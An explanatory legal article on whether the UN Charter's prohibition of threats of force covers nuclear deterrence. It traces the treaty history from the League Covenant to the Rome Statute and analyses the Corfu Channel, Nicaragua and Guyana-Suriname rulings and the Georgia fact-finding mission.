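# The UN Charter's ban on threats of force and nuclear deterrence

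## What the Charter forbids and what nuclear deterrence requires

The Charter of the United Nations is the UN's founding treaty and the main source of the law on when one state may use armed force against another. Governments signed it in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, about three weeks before the first test of a nuclear weapon. A single clause forbids members to attack each other or threaten to do so. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and many of them, along with allies that have none, rely for their security on a standing warning that an attacker would risk nuclear retaliation. Lawyers disagree about whether this warning is the kind of threat the Charter forbids, and the governments concerned continue to issue it.

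### The rule and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the Charter requires members to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The same verb governs both "threat" and "use", so as written, the duty not to threaten force is as broad as the duty not to use it. Lawyers generally take "force" to mean armed force, so a government that threatens a trade embargo may be coercing its neighbour but does not breach this article.

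Swaine (2025), in *Prohibiting Threats of Aggression*, argues that the bans on using force and on threatening it are increasingly decoupled, partly because the law on using force now recognises more serious grades, such as aggression, while the law on threats has no grades. Lawyers have also given threats far less attention, though there are signs that this is changing. The 2026 posts under the *Threat of force* heading on EJIL: Talk!, a blog for international lawyers, discuss President Trump's statements about annexing Greenland and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

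Article 2(4) mentions no particular weapon. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's principal court, drew the consequence in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons: the Charter's provisions on force apply whatever weapon a state uses, and they neither expressly prohibit nor permit nuclear ones. Under the Charter, then, a nuclear threat stands or falls by the same rules as a threat to send tanks. (Some later treaties do forbid nuclear threats by name, for the states that have joined them.)

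The Charter allows force in two situations. One is action by the Security Council, the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for peace. When the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may decide on sanctions under Article 41 or military action under Article 42. Article 42 measures include "demonstrations", or shows of force, so the Council can lawfully threaten force to back its demands.

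A decision of this kind needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. This power is called the veto, though the Charter does not use the word. When the Council deals with the peaceful settlement of a dispute, a member that is party to the dispute must abstain. This duty does not apply to sanctions or military action, so a permanent member can block enforcement against itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, recognises only the same five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states. *‘All Options Are on the Table’* (Cormier and Hood, 2026), a study of the legality of nuclear threats, lists four more nuclear-armed states outside that treaty's framework: India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Those four have no veto, but a friendly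 permanent member can use its veto for them.

According to Cormier and Hood, no state has yet threatened to use nuclear weapons in an operation that the Council had approved. The argument over nuclear threats is therefore almost entirely about the other exception, self-defence.

Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that one state may come to another's defence, which is the legal basis for military alliances. A state acting under the article must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do in the belief that law requires or allows it, adds two limits that Article 51 doesn't state. Force in self-defence must be necessary to stop or avert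 the attack, and it must be proportionate, meaning no greater than that purpose requires. The International Court of Justice confirmed that both conditions apply whatever means a state employs. It added that a proportionate response must also comply with humanitarian law, the rules on how war is fought, which bind the victim of an attack as much as the attacker.

Article 51 does not mention threats. It deals with a state that is already under attack (or, on the widely held view that Cormier and Hood report, faces an imminent one), whereas a government issues deterrent warnings in peacetime, perhaps decades before any attack. Cormier and Hood apply the article to these warnings by looking at the condition attached to the threat. If a state makes clear that it would fire only in response to an actual or imminent armed attack, the threatened act would meet Article 51's requirement on timing,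 but its necessity and proportionality would still need to be checked. This reading is sensible, but it is an inference from the right to use force and is not stated in the article.

### Judgments and advisory opinions

Outside the Security Council, the International Court of Justice is mainly responsible for applying these words to particular threats. It can do so in two forms, which carry quite different weight. The first is a judgment, which the Court gives when one state sues another and both have accepted its jurisdiction. Article 94 of the Charter obliges the parties to comply. If the loser refuses, the winner may turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

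Article 96 of the Charter lets the General Assembly or the Security Council ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question. The Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In its answer, the Court explained that it gives legal advice to the organ that requested the opinion, not to states, and that it states existing law and cannot legislate (International Court of Justice, 1996). A government therefore cannot disobey the 1996 opinion as it could disobey a judgment. It can still breach the Charter as the opinion interprets it, and if it says the Court misread the Charter, it has to explain why its own reading is better.

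### Threats, deterrence and compellence

The Charter does not define a threat. Lawyers most often quote Ian Brownlie's definition from *International Law and the Use of Force by States* (1963), which describes a threat of force as "an express or implied promise by a government of a ..." that is "conditional on non-acceptance of certain demands". A simple example is "if you refuse to give up the province, I will invade".

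The word "promise" means that the speaker must be offering to do the harm itself. A government that tells its neighbour about a third country's invasion plans has issued a warning, not a threat. The promise can be "implied" by a sudden build-up of troops or by a phrase such as "all tools at our disposal". Cormier and Hood add three requirements from later writing. The threat must be aimed at a specific target, it must reach that target, and it must be credible. Credibility is fairly easy to establish, because the target needs only good reason to believe that the other side is seriously considering force, not proof that it would use it.

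Brownlie's formula applies whatever the demand is, whether "give me the province" or "do not attack me". Scholars of strategy tell such cases apart using the American economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, an article on the ethics of threats, applies this distinction to conditional threats of harm. Deterrence means threatening harm so that another party does not do something, as in "if you cross the border, I will bomb your bases". Compellence means threatening harm so that the other party does something or stops what it is doing, as in "if you stay on the island past Friday, I will bomb your bases". The Soviet nuclear threat against Britain, France and Israel during the Suez crisis of 1956 was compellence, since the three had already attacked Egypt and Moscow wanted them to stop.

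Whether a threat is meant to deter or to compel does not settle whether it is lawful, and the Charter uses neither term. "If you join that alliance, I will invade" is deterrence, yet the International Court of Justice gave threats meant to steer another state's political or economic course as an example of illegal threats. "If you do not leave my territory, I will drive you out" is compellence, but Article 51 may well entitle the victim of an invasion to say it.

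### How a deterrent posture works

A deterrent posture is the standing arrangement of weapons, doctrine and public statements by which a state signals that it would retaliate if attacked. The state must be able to retaliate, which in the nuclear case means that enough of its weapons would survive an enemy's first strike. It must also show that it is willing to retaliate, because its weapons deter no one if no one expects it to use them. Governments show this through published doctrines, speeches, exercises and patrols.

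The threat is also conditional. Some governments threaten to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack; others extend the threat to chemical or biological attacks, to conventional attacks that they could not otherwise stop, or to anything that endangers their "vital interests". The target must expect retaliation if it attacks and safety if it does not, since a government that expects a nuclear strike either way has little reason to hold back.

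Deterrence depends heavily on whether a potential attacker believes that the victim would retaliate. Suppose a government expects to gain G from an attack and to suffer harm H if the victim retaliates, and it puts the chance of retaliation at p. In the simplest model, it holds back when p × H is greater than G. If the harm would be a thousand times the gain, any chance above one in a thousand is enough to deter it. This helps explain how nuclear weapons can deter even when retaliation looks unlikely, and why governments can be vague about the circumstances in which they would use them. But if the attacker puts p at zero, the model predicts no deterrence, however large the victim's arsenal. Real governments do not calculate this precisely, and they may misjudge all three quantities.

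Nuclear deterrence is legally difficult because it depends on credibility, which is also one of the things that turn a statement into a threat under Article 2(4). The International Court of Justice has said that, to be effective, the policy of deterrence "necessitates that the intention to use nuclear weapons be credible". Whatever a government does to make its deterrent more convincing, such as naming the adversary, rehearsing the strike or having its leader repeat the warning, also makes it look more like the conduct the Charter forbids. Bluffing does not avoid the problem, because a threat is as credible in law as it is in strategy if the adversary has good reason to believe it, even when the president has privately resolved never to fire.

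### Two simple answers

One response is that all nuclear deterrence is illegal, because the Charter bans threats of force and every deterrence doctrine contains one. Cormier and Hood cite Brian Drummond as a scholar who holds that Article 2(4) never permits deterrence policies. They agree that all the doctrines contain threats, but they think most fall outside the article because they do not single out a particular state.

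The syllogism has the merit of taking the word "threat" at face value, but it would prohibit much more than nuclear deterrence. A small country that tells a large neighbour "if you invade, we will fight" has also made a conditional promise of force against a specific target, and it would be strange if the country could lawfully fight but not lawfully say so beforehand. A rule with that result is a flat ban, which forbids a threat whether or not the threatened act is legal. Whether Article 2(4) is such a ban depends on its text and on how courts and states have read it. The 1996 opinion answered the question by tying the legality of a threat to the legality of the force threatened.

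The opposite response is that all defensive threats are legal, because a state that may defend itself may also announce that it will. This deals well with the small country, but it considers only the occasion for force and ignores the amount. A threat to destroy an enemy's cities in return for a border skirmish is defensive in its timing, but carrying it out would be neither necessary nor proportionate. Another problem is that governments label their own threats, and few have ever described one as aggressive. Humanitarian law raises a further problem, since even a justified defender may not target civilians. Weiner (2026), in *Threatening to Use Force Illegally*, examines threats of force that would violate that law and finds important implications for nuclear deterrence in American targeting policy. He argues that states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection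 of war victims, would breach their duty to ensure respect for the treaty simply by threatening blatant violations.

Several kinds of evidence bear on both answers, but none can settle either alone. Treaty texts show what states agreed to, and they are clearest where the wording is specific, which the word "threat" is not. Rulings show how judges read those words, usually in disputes over a few ships or a stretch of sea rather than an arsenal. Crises show whether governments obey the rule and what happens to them when they do not, but a single dramatic case can mislead, so counts of many crises are needed too. Deterrence is especially hard to observe in this record because it succeeds when no attack comes, and there may have been no attack simply because nobody was planning one.

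## The treaty texts and their drafting history

*Threats of Force and International Law* (Kleczkowska, 2023) finds no treaty or customary rule against threatening another state with war before the UN Charter was adopted in 1945. In 1854, for example, the American commodore Matthew Perry warned Japan that he would land with his men and stay until it met his government's requests. Japan signed the Treaty of Kanagawa, which was legally binding despite the threat.

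The Third Hague Convention of 1907 required its parties to give a warning before they opened hostilities, and one permitted form of warning was itself a threat, an ultimatum with a conditional declaration of war. Roscini (2015), in *Threats of Armed Force and Contemporary International Law*, quotes the 1952 edition of Oppenheim's treatise, which explains that these provisions are now largely obsolete between UN members because a state that may not threaten force can hardly have a duty to issue an ultimatum.

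### The League Covenant and the Kellogg-Briand Pact

The Covenant of the League of Nations, adopted in 1919, gave states a procedure for dealing with threats but did not prohibit them. Article 11 declared "any war or threat of war" a matter of concern to the whole League and let any member call a meeting of the Council. Article 10 required the Council to advise members on how to respond to a threat of aggression. The sanctions in Article 16 applied only to a member that went to war in breach of its obligations.

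Bulgaria invoked Articles 10 and 11 in October 1925, after frontier guards exchanged shots and Greek troops crossed the border. The Council asked both sides to withdraw, then gave them 24 hours, and Greece pulled out two days later. Because Greek troops had already entered Bulgaria, the episode is weak evidence that the League could have dealt with a threat made without an invasion, though Kleczkowska discusses it as a case about threats of war.

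Article 8 of the Geneva Protocol of 1924 would have obliged states to abstain from any act that might constitute a threat of aggression, but Britain rejected the Protocol and it never came into force. The governments that negotiated the Kellogg-Briand Pact four years later therefore had a model for a ban on threats, but the Pact does not mention threats. In it, they renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle disputes only by peaceful means. Kleczkowska reports that the preparatory work shows no intention to cover threats.

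Some lawyers nevertheless read the Pact as banning threats. The International Law Association, a private body, resolved at Budapest in 1934 that a signatory would violate the Pact by threatening armed force to settle a dispute. Brownlie later argued that the phrase "instrument of national policy" also covers ultimatums. Kleczkowska replies that states did not share this view and that none of them invoked the Pact against a threat in the interwar period. However, she reports in a footnote that on 1 October 1938 the Czechoslovak minister in Washington told the US Secretary of State that a Polish ultimatum demanding the duchy of Teschen violated the Pact. This shows that at least one government used the argument, but a single protest from a country that was losing territory does not establish that states generally read the Pact this way.

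### The ultimatums to Austria and Czechoslovakia

Germany took two countries in 1938 and 1939 largely by threatening them. On 11 March 1938 Hitler sent the Austrian chancellor, Kurt von Schuschnigg, two ultimatums requiring him to cancel a plebiscite on independence and resign within three hours. Schuschnigg gave way, German troops marched in the next day, and Germany annexed Austria on 13 March. A year later the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, went to Berlin at Hitler's invitation. Hermann Göring threatened to destroy Prague from the air, and Hácha signed an agreement that placed the Czech lands under German rule.

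The Nuremberg indictment accused the surviving Nazi leaders of contemplating "threat of force, force, and aggressive war". The legal scholar Francis Grimal, whom Kleczkowska quotes, goes too far in considering this a judicial recognition that international law prohibits threats, because prosecutors wrote the indictment. The tribunal's charter defined crimes against peace as planning, preparing, starting or waging a war of aggression. The judges described German ultimatums as steps in a plan for such wars, and they convicted nobody of making a threat as such. They gave their judgment in October 1946, more than a year after states had written the ban on threats into the UN Charter.

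### Dumbarton Oaks and San Francisco

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on a first draft of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944. It required members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" in any manner inconsistent with the organisation's purposes. Sturchler, in *The Threat of Force in International Law*, traces the wording to the US State Department, which had prepared it before the talks. By his account, the drafters mainly wanted to avoid the word "war", because governments had evaded the League of Nations Covenant by not calling their military actions wars. "Threat" and "force" were to describe a single wrong that no government could escape by calling it something else. If he is right, threats entered the Charter as part of a broader ban on violence, without a separate theory of why they were wrong.

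Fifty states negotiated the final text at San Francisco between April and June 1945, and added the words on territorial integrity and political independence. Kleczkowska lists proposals on the clause from Australia, Bolivia, Brazil, Iran, the Netherlands, Norway and Panama, and notes that the ban on threats remained throughout. She reports no comparable debate about what makes a statement or a troop movement a threat, and the delegates left the term undefined.

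The delegates argued about what kind of harm the clause should cover. Brazil proposed also forbidding "the threat or use of economic measures" inconsistent with the UN's purposes, but the conference rejected the amendment. Roscini relies on this vote to argue that Article 2(4) concerns only armed force. The inference is fair, though lawyers returned to the question after the 1973 oil embargo, which Brosche examined under the same article in *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure Against Chile*. We can learn little about threats from the amendment, since Brazil applied the same words, "threat or use", to economic measures.

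This silence supports only limited conclusions. The Office of the Historian's *Introductory Note by the Editor* explains that the conference's committee papers were generally agendas, summary reports and working documents, and that only the plenary sessions had verbatim minutes for free distribution. A delegate may have asked what "threat" meant without the question being recorded in a summary.

A committee on regional arrangements worked out Article 51, on self-defence, separately from the general principles in Article 2. According to *Individual and Collective Self-Defense in Article 51 of the Charter*, Latin American governments feared that a veto in the Security Council would block action under the Act of Chapultepec, their new regional defence agreement. Article 51 does not mention defensive threats, but because the committee was addressing a problem about alliances and the veto, this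 omission is poor evidence that it meant either to allow or to forbid such threats.

The San Francisco records can show nothing about nuclear deterrence, because the delegates signed the Charter before the first atomic test. They knew about military alliances and large standing armies, but one can only guess how they would have extended their views on these to a permanent threat of nuclear retaliation.

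The later texts differ because states negotiated them while thousands of nuclear weapons were deployed. Sturchler finds that UN resolutions and nearly all the important security treaties after 1945 repeat the formula "threat or use of force", and that none provides a basis for elaborating on threats. He attributes this partly to the Cold War. American leaders had concluded from Hitler's gains at Munich in 1938 that they must oppose an aggressor from the start with force or the promise of it, so within a few years the history of German threats had become a justification for making threats in response.

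### Treaties signed under threat

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, contains the clearest legal consequence of a threat. Article 52 voids any treaty that a state obtained by threatening or using force contrary to the Charter's principles. An earlier inter-American conference, held in 1889–90, had called for nullifying any surrender of territory made under threat of war, but its resolution never became binding.

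Article 52 has three conditions. There must be a threat or use of force, which excludes ordinary diplomatic pressure. The threat or force must have procured the treaty, so a state that would have signed anyway cannot rely on the article. It must also violate the principles of the Charter. This last condition protects many peace treaties. If a country has driven back an invader and threatens to continue a lawful defence until the invader signs, Article 52 does not invalidate the treaty.

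If the conditions are met, the whole treaty is void. The victim cannot keep selected clauses, and it does not lose its claim by having accepted the treaty for years.

Economic pressure came up again at Vienna. A group of mostly developing states wanted Article 52 to cover it, but Western governments objected. The conference left the article unchanged and settled for a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion. Brazil's attempt in 1945 had much the same result.

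Article 52 is a narrow remedy in the German cases. It would apply to the agreement that Hácha signed in Berlin, but not to the ultimatums to Schuschnigg, who cancelled a vote and resigned in response but signed no treaty. It also has little to do with deterrence, because a successful deterrent threat leads the other side to do nothing, so there is no treaty to void.

### The declarations of 1970, 1974 and 1987

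The UN General Assembly cannot make binding law on the use of force, but lawyers use its declarations as evidence of how states understand the Charter. The most important is the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970. Work on it began in December 1962, when the Assembly included the ban on the threat or use of force in a list of principles for study, according to a United Nations committee paper.

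In the committee, the delegate of Madagascar argued that a state could make a threat without any armed forces, for instance by interrupting economic relations or communications. Kleczkowska finds this unconvincing because it assumes that "force" includes economic measures. The finished Declaration deals with economic coercion separately, under the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs.

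The Declaration calls both the threat and the use of force violations of international law, and it denies legal recognition to any territory that a state acquires by either. But the only crime it mentions is a war of aggression, which it calls a crime against the peace.

The 1974 Definition of Aggression is narrower than the Charter's ban because it covers the use of armed force by one state against another, such as invasion, bombardment or blockade, but not a threat alone. The UN had struggled to define aggression for more than two decades, and in 1973 the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation, urged governments to use the period of détente to agree on a definition.

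In a 1952 report on defining aggression, which Roscini quotes, the UN Secretary-General compared the difference between threatening force and using it to the difference between a threat to kill and murder. The person who utters the threat, he noted, may not intend to carry it out. He added that veiled threats can be very effective yet hard to detect. The doubt about intent is a reason to punish threats less severely than force, and a tribunal might struggle to punish them at all because they can be hard to detect.

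The 1987 Declaration on non-use of force grew out of a more ambitious Soviet proposal for a world treaty, which a United Nations special committee was already debating in 1979. After years of disagreement, the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead. It expressly states that an unlawful threat, like an unlawful use of force, entails a state's international responsibility, meaning that the state must answer for the breach under the general law on wrongful acts. It also states that nothing in it enlarges or diminishes the Charter's own rules. It therefore strengthens the case that threats matter legally but does not help to identify them.

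### Threats and the crime of aggression

For about four decades the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, planned to make threats of aggression a crime. Its first draft code of offences against the peace, finished in 1954, listed a threat by a state's authorities to resort to aggression as a separate offence. In 1989 the Commission wrote, in a passage Roscini quotes, that such a threat could consist of declarations, messages between governments, or demonstrations of force such as massing troops near a border.

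Kleczkowska cites several members of the Commission who thought that an offence of this kind would rest on a subjective test, since one government may be alarmed by a statement that another would dismiss. Another member, Edilbert Razafindralambo, held that a statement should count only if physical acts backed it up. Some members had said in 1951 that a threat to use force in conformity with the Charter is not unlawful, which is close to the position the International Court of Justice took in 1996.

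In 1995 the Commission's special rapporteur, Doudou Thiam, left the threat of aggression out of his revised list after governments had criticised several of the proposed crimes. The final draft code of 1996 contains five crimes, including aggression but not the threat of it. Colonial domination was removed from the list at the same time as the threat of aggression, and nobody takes that as an endorsement of colonialism. The removal of threats likewise does not show that governments thought them lawful, because the Commission was deciding which acts should send individuals to prison.

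The International Criminal Court tries individuals. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, listed aggression as a crime, but the parties did not define it until they met in Kampala in 2010. Under the definition they adopted, a political or military leader commits the crime by planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression that manifestly violates the Charter. Here too, an act of aggression means a use of armed force. Smith (2018), in *Post-1996 Scholarly Interpretations of the Legal Status of Threat of Force*, records that preparatory meetings had considered and rejected drafts that included threats.

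Smith explains that "planning" and "preparing" aggression are criminal under the Statute only if armed force follows, so these words do not cover threats alone. Under this definition, a president who masses troops on a border and forces a neighbor to cede a province without firing a shot has not committed the crime of aggression. That changes if the troops then cross the border to occupy the province, because invasion is a use of force even when nobody resists.

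### Which consequences attach to threats

Kleczkowska argues that breaking the ban on threats has largely the same legal consequences as breaking the ban on force, although these texts could be read as attaching consequences only to force. She regards the two bans as separate rules, but argues that an illegal threat can also create obligations for the state that made it and invalidate what it gained.

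Both positions are partly right, depending on the legal consequence in question. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the main binding provision that names threats and attaches a penalty to them. The rule of non-recognition also covers territory taken by threat, and a threat gives rise to state responsibility, as any breach of international law does. But a leader can be tried for aggression only if armed force has been used, and a state may respond with force only under Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to an armed attack.

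Alliances follow the same pattern. In Article 1 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members promise to refrain from the threat or use of force. Article 5 requires them to assist each other once an armed attack occurs, while Article 4 entitles a member that feels threatened to consultations. The law therefore treats threats and force most differently where the consequences are most severe. This is defensible because letting states answer threats with force would start wars that might otherwise not happen.

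The Security Council could narrow the gap, because its powers extend to any threat to the peace. Roscini points to a 1986 resolution in which the Council called South Africa's threats against neighbouring states a threat to the peace. Kleczkowska finds, however, that international bodies rarely condemn threats and seldom do more than acknowledge a complaint about one.

This leaves very few legal remedies against a nuclear deterrent posture. Such a posture normally produces no treaty that could be voided and no territorial gain that other states could refuse to recognize, and the crime of aggression does not cover it. A targeted state could still invoke state responsibility, if it found a court with jurisdiction, or complain to the Security Council, where five nuclear-armed states hold a veto.

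## Court rulings on threats made without nuclear weapons

Few complaints about threats of force have ended in a ruling. Those rulings concern warships in a strait, military exercises near a border and an oil rig in disputed waters. They show how judges decide whether an act is a threat and what they are willing to do if it is.

### British warships in the Corfu Channel

The strait between Corfu and the mainland runs partly through Albanian waters. On 15 May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers in the strait for twelve minutes without hitting them. Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass. Britain answered that international law gives ships a right of innocent passage through such straits, meaning peaceful passage that the coastal state may not refuse. In a note of 2 August, Britain warned that its warships would return fire if Albanian batteries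 fired on them again.

The following month the Admiralty told its Mediterranean commander that the British government wanted to know whether the Albanians "have learnt to behave themselves". On 22 October he sent two cruisers and two destroyers through the strait with their crews at action stations. Both destroyers struck mines, and dozens of sailors died. On 12 and 13 November British minesweepers swept the channel against Albania's clearly expressed wish, while an aircraft carrier, cruisers and other warships protected them.

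Britain and Albania agreed to ask the International Court of Justice whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and whether Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. They did not ask about Article 2(4), so the judges discussed intimidation only as part of the sovereignty question. Albania argued that the October passage was a political mission with more ships and guns than navigation required. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court accepted much of this argument and concluded that Britain must have intended both to test Albania's attitude and to "demonstrate such force that she would abstain from firing again".

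The Court nevertheless found, by fourteen votes to two, that the October passage was lawful. Britain had a right to use the strait, and Albania had illegally denied it. The British also showed some restraint. Their ships sailed in line, not in combat formation, with their guns unloaded and in the normal peacetime position, and did not fire even after the explosions. The judges thought it reasonable to have crews at action stations after the shooting in May.

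The judges unanimously condemned the November sweep. Britain admitted that it could not justify the operation as innocent passage, but argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. It described this as a form of intervention and as self-help. The Court rejected both arguments. It called the supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" and observed that only the most powerful states could use it.

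The Court dismissed Albania's complaint that the covering force, which included an aircraft carrier, was too large. British ships had come under fire in the region in May and struck mines there in October, and the British commander had kept his ships away from the coast. The judges did not consider the minesweeping operation a demonstration of force meant to put political pressure on Albania. The Court ruled differently on the two operations because Britain had a right to sail through the strait but no right to sweep mines in another state's waters without its consent.

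As a remedy, the Court declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. Albania's counsel had not asked for money, because the sweep had caused no damage.

The case gives some support to the view that a state may threaten force to deter an attack. The August note was an explicit conditional threat, and the Court recounted it without criticism. But no one had asked the judges to rule on the note separately.

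### American exercises near Nicaragua

Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984, mainly over American support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. In its submissions, which the magazine Envío printed in *Central America*, Nicaragua accused the United States of using "force and the threat of force". It also complained about joint exercises that American troops had held with Honduras near the Nicaraguan border. Nicaragua saw these as an attempt to frighten it into accepting American political demands.

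The United States did not appear when the Court heard the merits. It had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about disputes under multilateral treaties, which prevented the judges from applying the Charter directly. They applied customary law instead and found that it contained the same basic ban on the threat or use of force.

In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the Court was not satisfied that the US military exercises, in the circumstances in which they were held, had breached the ban on threats of force. It held that the United States owed reparation for other acts it found unlawful, including mining Nicaraguan ports and arming and training the contras, but it ordered no remedy for the exercises.

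The reference to circumstances implies that an exercise could be an illegal threat in other circumstances, but the Court did not say which. Its finding therefore mainly helps rebut the argument that every large exercise near an unfriendly state's border is unlawful.

### Suriname's order to an oil rig

Guyana and Suriname, neighbours on the north coast of South America, disputed their maritime boundary. In 2000 the oil company CGX, licensed by Guyana, began exploratory drilling in the disputed area. Suriname had objected in diplomatic notes. Around midnight on 3 June, two Surinamese navy patrol boats approached the company's rig, the *C.E. Thornton*, and shone searchlights on it. The navy ordered the rig by radio to leave within twelve hours, or "the consequences will be yours". The crew asked for more time and got 24 hours, and the rig left.

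Guyana took the matter to a five-member arbitral tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United Nations' *Award in the arbitration regarding the delimitation of the maritime boundary* (2007) records the testimony. Edward Netterville, the rig supervisor, understood the order to mean that the gunboats might use armed force. Graham Barber, the manager responsible for the operation, testified that he and his colleagues saw no alternative to leaving. Major J.P. Jones, who gave the order for Suriname, said he would definitely not have used force. He had no instructions to do so and no suitable weapons.

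The tribunal held that Jones had explicitly threatened that force might be used if the rig stayed. It considered the wording of his order sufficient, even though he had never said what the "consequences" would be, and it did not decide whether he was bluffing.

Suriname mainly argued that the patrol had been enforcing the law. Its mining decree made unlicensed mining a crime, and the government had consulted its attorney general before the operation. One of the patrol captains said the operation was much like his usual work of expelling unlicensed fishermen. Suriname also relied on *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, a 1998 case in which the International Court of Justice treated boarding, inspection, arrest and minimum force as ordinary parts of enforcing fishing rules. Guyana replied that the 1998 case concerned fishing boats on the high seas and decided only how far Canada had accepted the Court's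 jurisdiction.

The tribunal agreed with Suriname that a state may use force to enforce its laws at sea if the force is "unavoidable, reasonable and necessary". But it thought the patrol's action was "more akin to a threat of military action" than to policing, mainly because of the evidence of Netterville and Barber.

That reasoning is thin. Both men worked on the operation that Suriname expelled, Guyana had submitted their statements, and the tribunal did not list the features that separate a police warning from a military one. The record does contain some of these features. Jones had no instructions to board the rig and did not consider doing so, so the patrol took no step towards inspecting it or arresting anyone for unlicensed drilling. And the dispute was really with Guyana, which had authorised the drilling and claimed the same waters.

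Suriname also argued that the order was a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. The tribunal rejected this argument because countermeasures may not include threats of force. Suriname could have used the Convention's compulsory procedures and, if the drilling required an urgent response, asked for provisional measures.

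The tribunal unanimously declared that the expulsion was a threat of force in breach of the Charter, the Convention and general international law. It refused to order Suriname not to make further threats, which it thought unnecessary because the same award fixed the boundary and gave Guyana undisputed title to the place where the incident had happened. It also rejected Guyana's claim for lost investment and licence fees because Guyana had not proved its losses. Damages therefore remain available in principle, and a state with better evidence of its losses might win them.

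The tribunal also found that both states had failed to make every effort to reach an interim arrangement, and that Guyana should have told Suriname about the drilling directly instead of leaving it to learn from the company's announcements.

### The fact-finding mission on Georgia

In August 2008 Georgia and Russia fought a short war over Georgia's breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. The Council of the European Union then set up a fact-finding mission, which published IIFFMCG, *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (2009). Its lawyers applied Article 2(4) to months of conduct before the war and defined a threat more fully than the judges had, though the mission was not a court and its findings were not binding.

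According to the IIFFMCG, a threat is credible when it "appears rational that it may be implemented". A threat can be credible without certainty that force will follow, and without a deadline or ultimatum. An official statement may qualify if it is reasonably specific about the demand and the consequences of refusal.

Military movements can also amount to a threat, although many are routine. The mission looked for hostile intent by considering whether a movement was out of the ordinary, suspiciously timed, larger than usual or close to the other side, whether it resembled the operation a real clash would require, and whether it carried an obvious foreign-policy message. Limited uses of force, such as border incidents, may also be threats if they create fear of larger ones.

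Applying these criteria, the mission found that Georgia had threatened force through surveillance flights over Abkhazia, repeated exchanges of fire in South Ossetia and a military build-up with American help. Georgia could hardly have done Russia serious harm, but the mission considered this irrelevant because Georgia had signalled it was ready to fight. The mission did not count Georgia's July exercise with American troops as a threat, since it seemed routine and without hostile purpose.

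Russia had flown warplanes over the breakaway regions and sent more troops to Abkhazia. In April its foreign ministry had said that it would use military means to defend its "compatriots" there if war broke out. In July Russia had held a large exercise, officially a regular one, after which some of the troops stayed in the area on higher alert. The mission concluded that these actions together amounted to a threat. It called the conduct of the South Ossetian and Abkhaz authorities only potentially contrary to the article.

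The mission accepted that states may make threats in self-defence if the threats are "narrowly construed to deter an attack", necessary and proportionate. Russia went further by also using its threats to seek political concessions.

The method has two weaknesses. By adding up many acts, the mission left it unclear which of them a government would have had to avoid. Its lawyers also knew that a war had followed, which makes earlier movements look more menacing. In a footnote, they wrongly reported that the International Court of Justice had held the American exercises near Nicaragua to be a threat, when the Court had declined to do so. The Court's reference to circumstances still supports the mission's wider point that a threat can be implicit, but the Nicaragua case cannot serve as an example of judges finding an exercise illegal.

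### How judges recognise an unlawful threat

A government can threaten force without mentioning it. A navy's warning of "consequences" counted as a threat when it was given at night to a rig the navy had surrounded with searchlights. Whether vague words or the movements of ships and troops amount to a threat depends on the circumstances, which is why the Georgia mission treated one exercise as routine and another as menacing.

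In both naval cases, the target and the demand were clear. Albania was to stop shooting, and the rig was to leave. The Georgia mission required less clarity, since it inferred the message partly from a pattern of flights and deployments.

A threat's credibility depends on what the target reasonably believes, so Jones's private decision not to fire did not help Suriname, and Georgia's weakness did not make its conduct harmless. A government's purpose still affects whether its threat is lawful. The Court used the Admiralty's telegrams to work out why Britain had sent the warships, and then asked whether that purpose was legitimate.

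The Corfu Channel judgment and the ruling on the rig incident are hard to reconcile. In 1949 the Court allowed Britain's navy to make a show of force to assert a right, but in 2007 the tribunal told Suriname to settle its dispute through negotiation or legal proceedings. The best explanation is that Britain threatened only to return fire, while Suriname threatened people who had attacked nobody. This distinction also fits the Georgia mission's exception for threats that deter an attack, and is broadly consistent with the 1996 opinion, which the tribunal quoted.

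Each government believed it had a right to be in or control the waters concerned, and the Court did not confirm Britain's right until 1949. A state's belief in its own claim cannot be a sufficient defence, or the ban would fail in most territorial disputes. The tribunal quoted the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's warning that an exception for disputed land would leave "a large and dangerous hole" in the law.

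### Consent and remedies

The three court cases span almost six decades, and only the 2007 award contains a clear finding that a state broke the Charter by threatening force. Judges have had few chances to refine the law because they can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Britain and Albania consented by signing a special agreement. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, with reservations, but then stayed away from the merits hearings.

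Guyana could sue Suriname because both countries had joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, but *Guyana Suriname arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention*, published by International Law Observer, called the tribunal's decision to rule on a Charter claim controversial. The Convention specifies which law a tribunal should apply, but this does not necessarily allow the tribunal to decide separate claims under other treaties.

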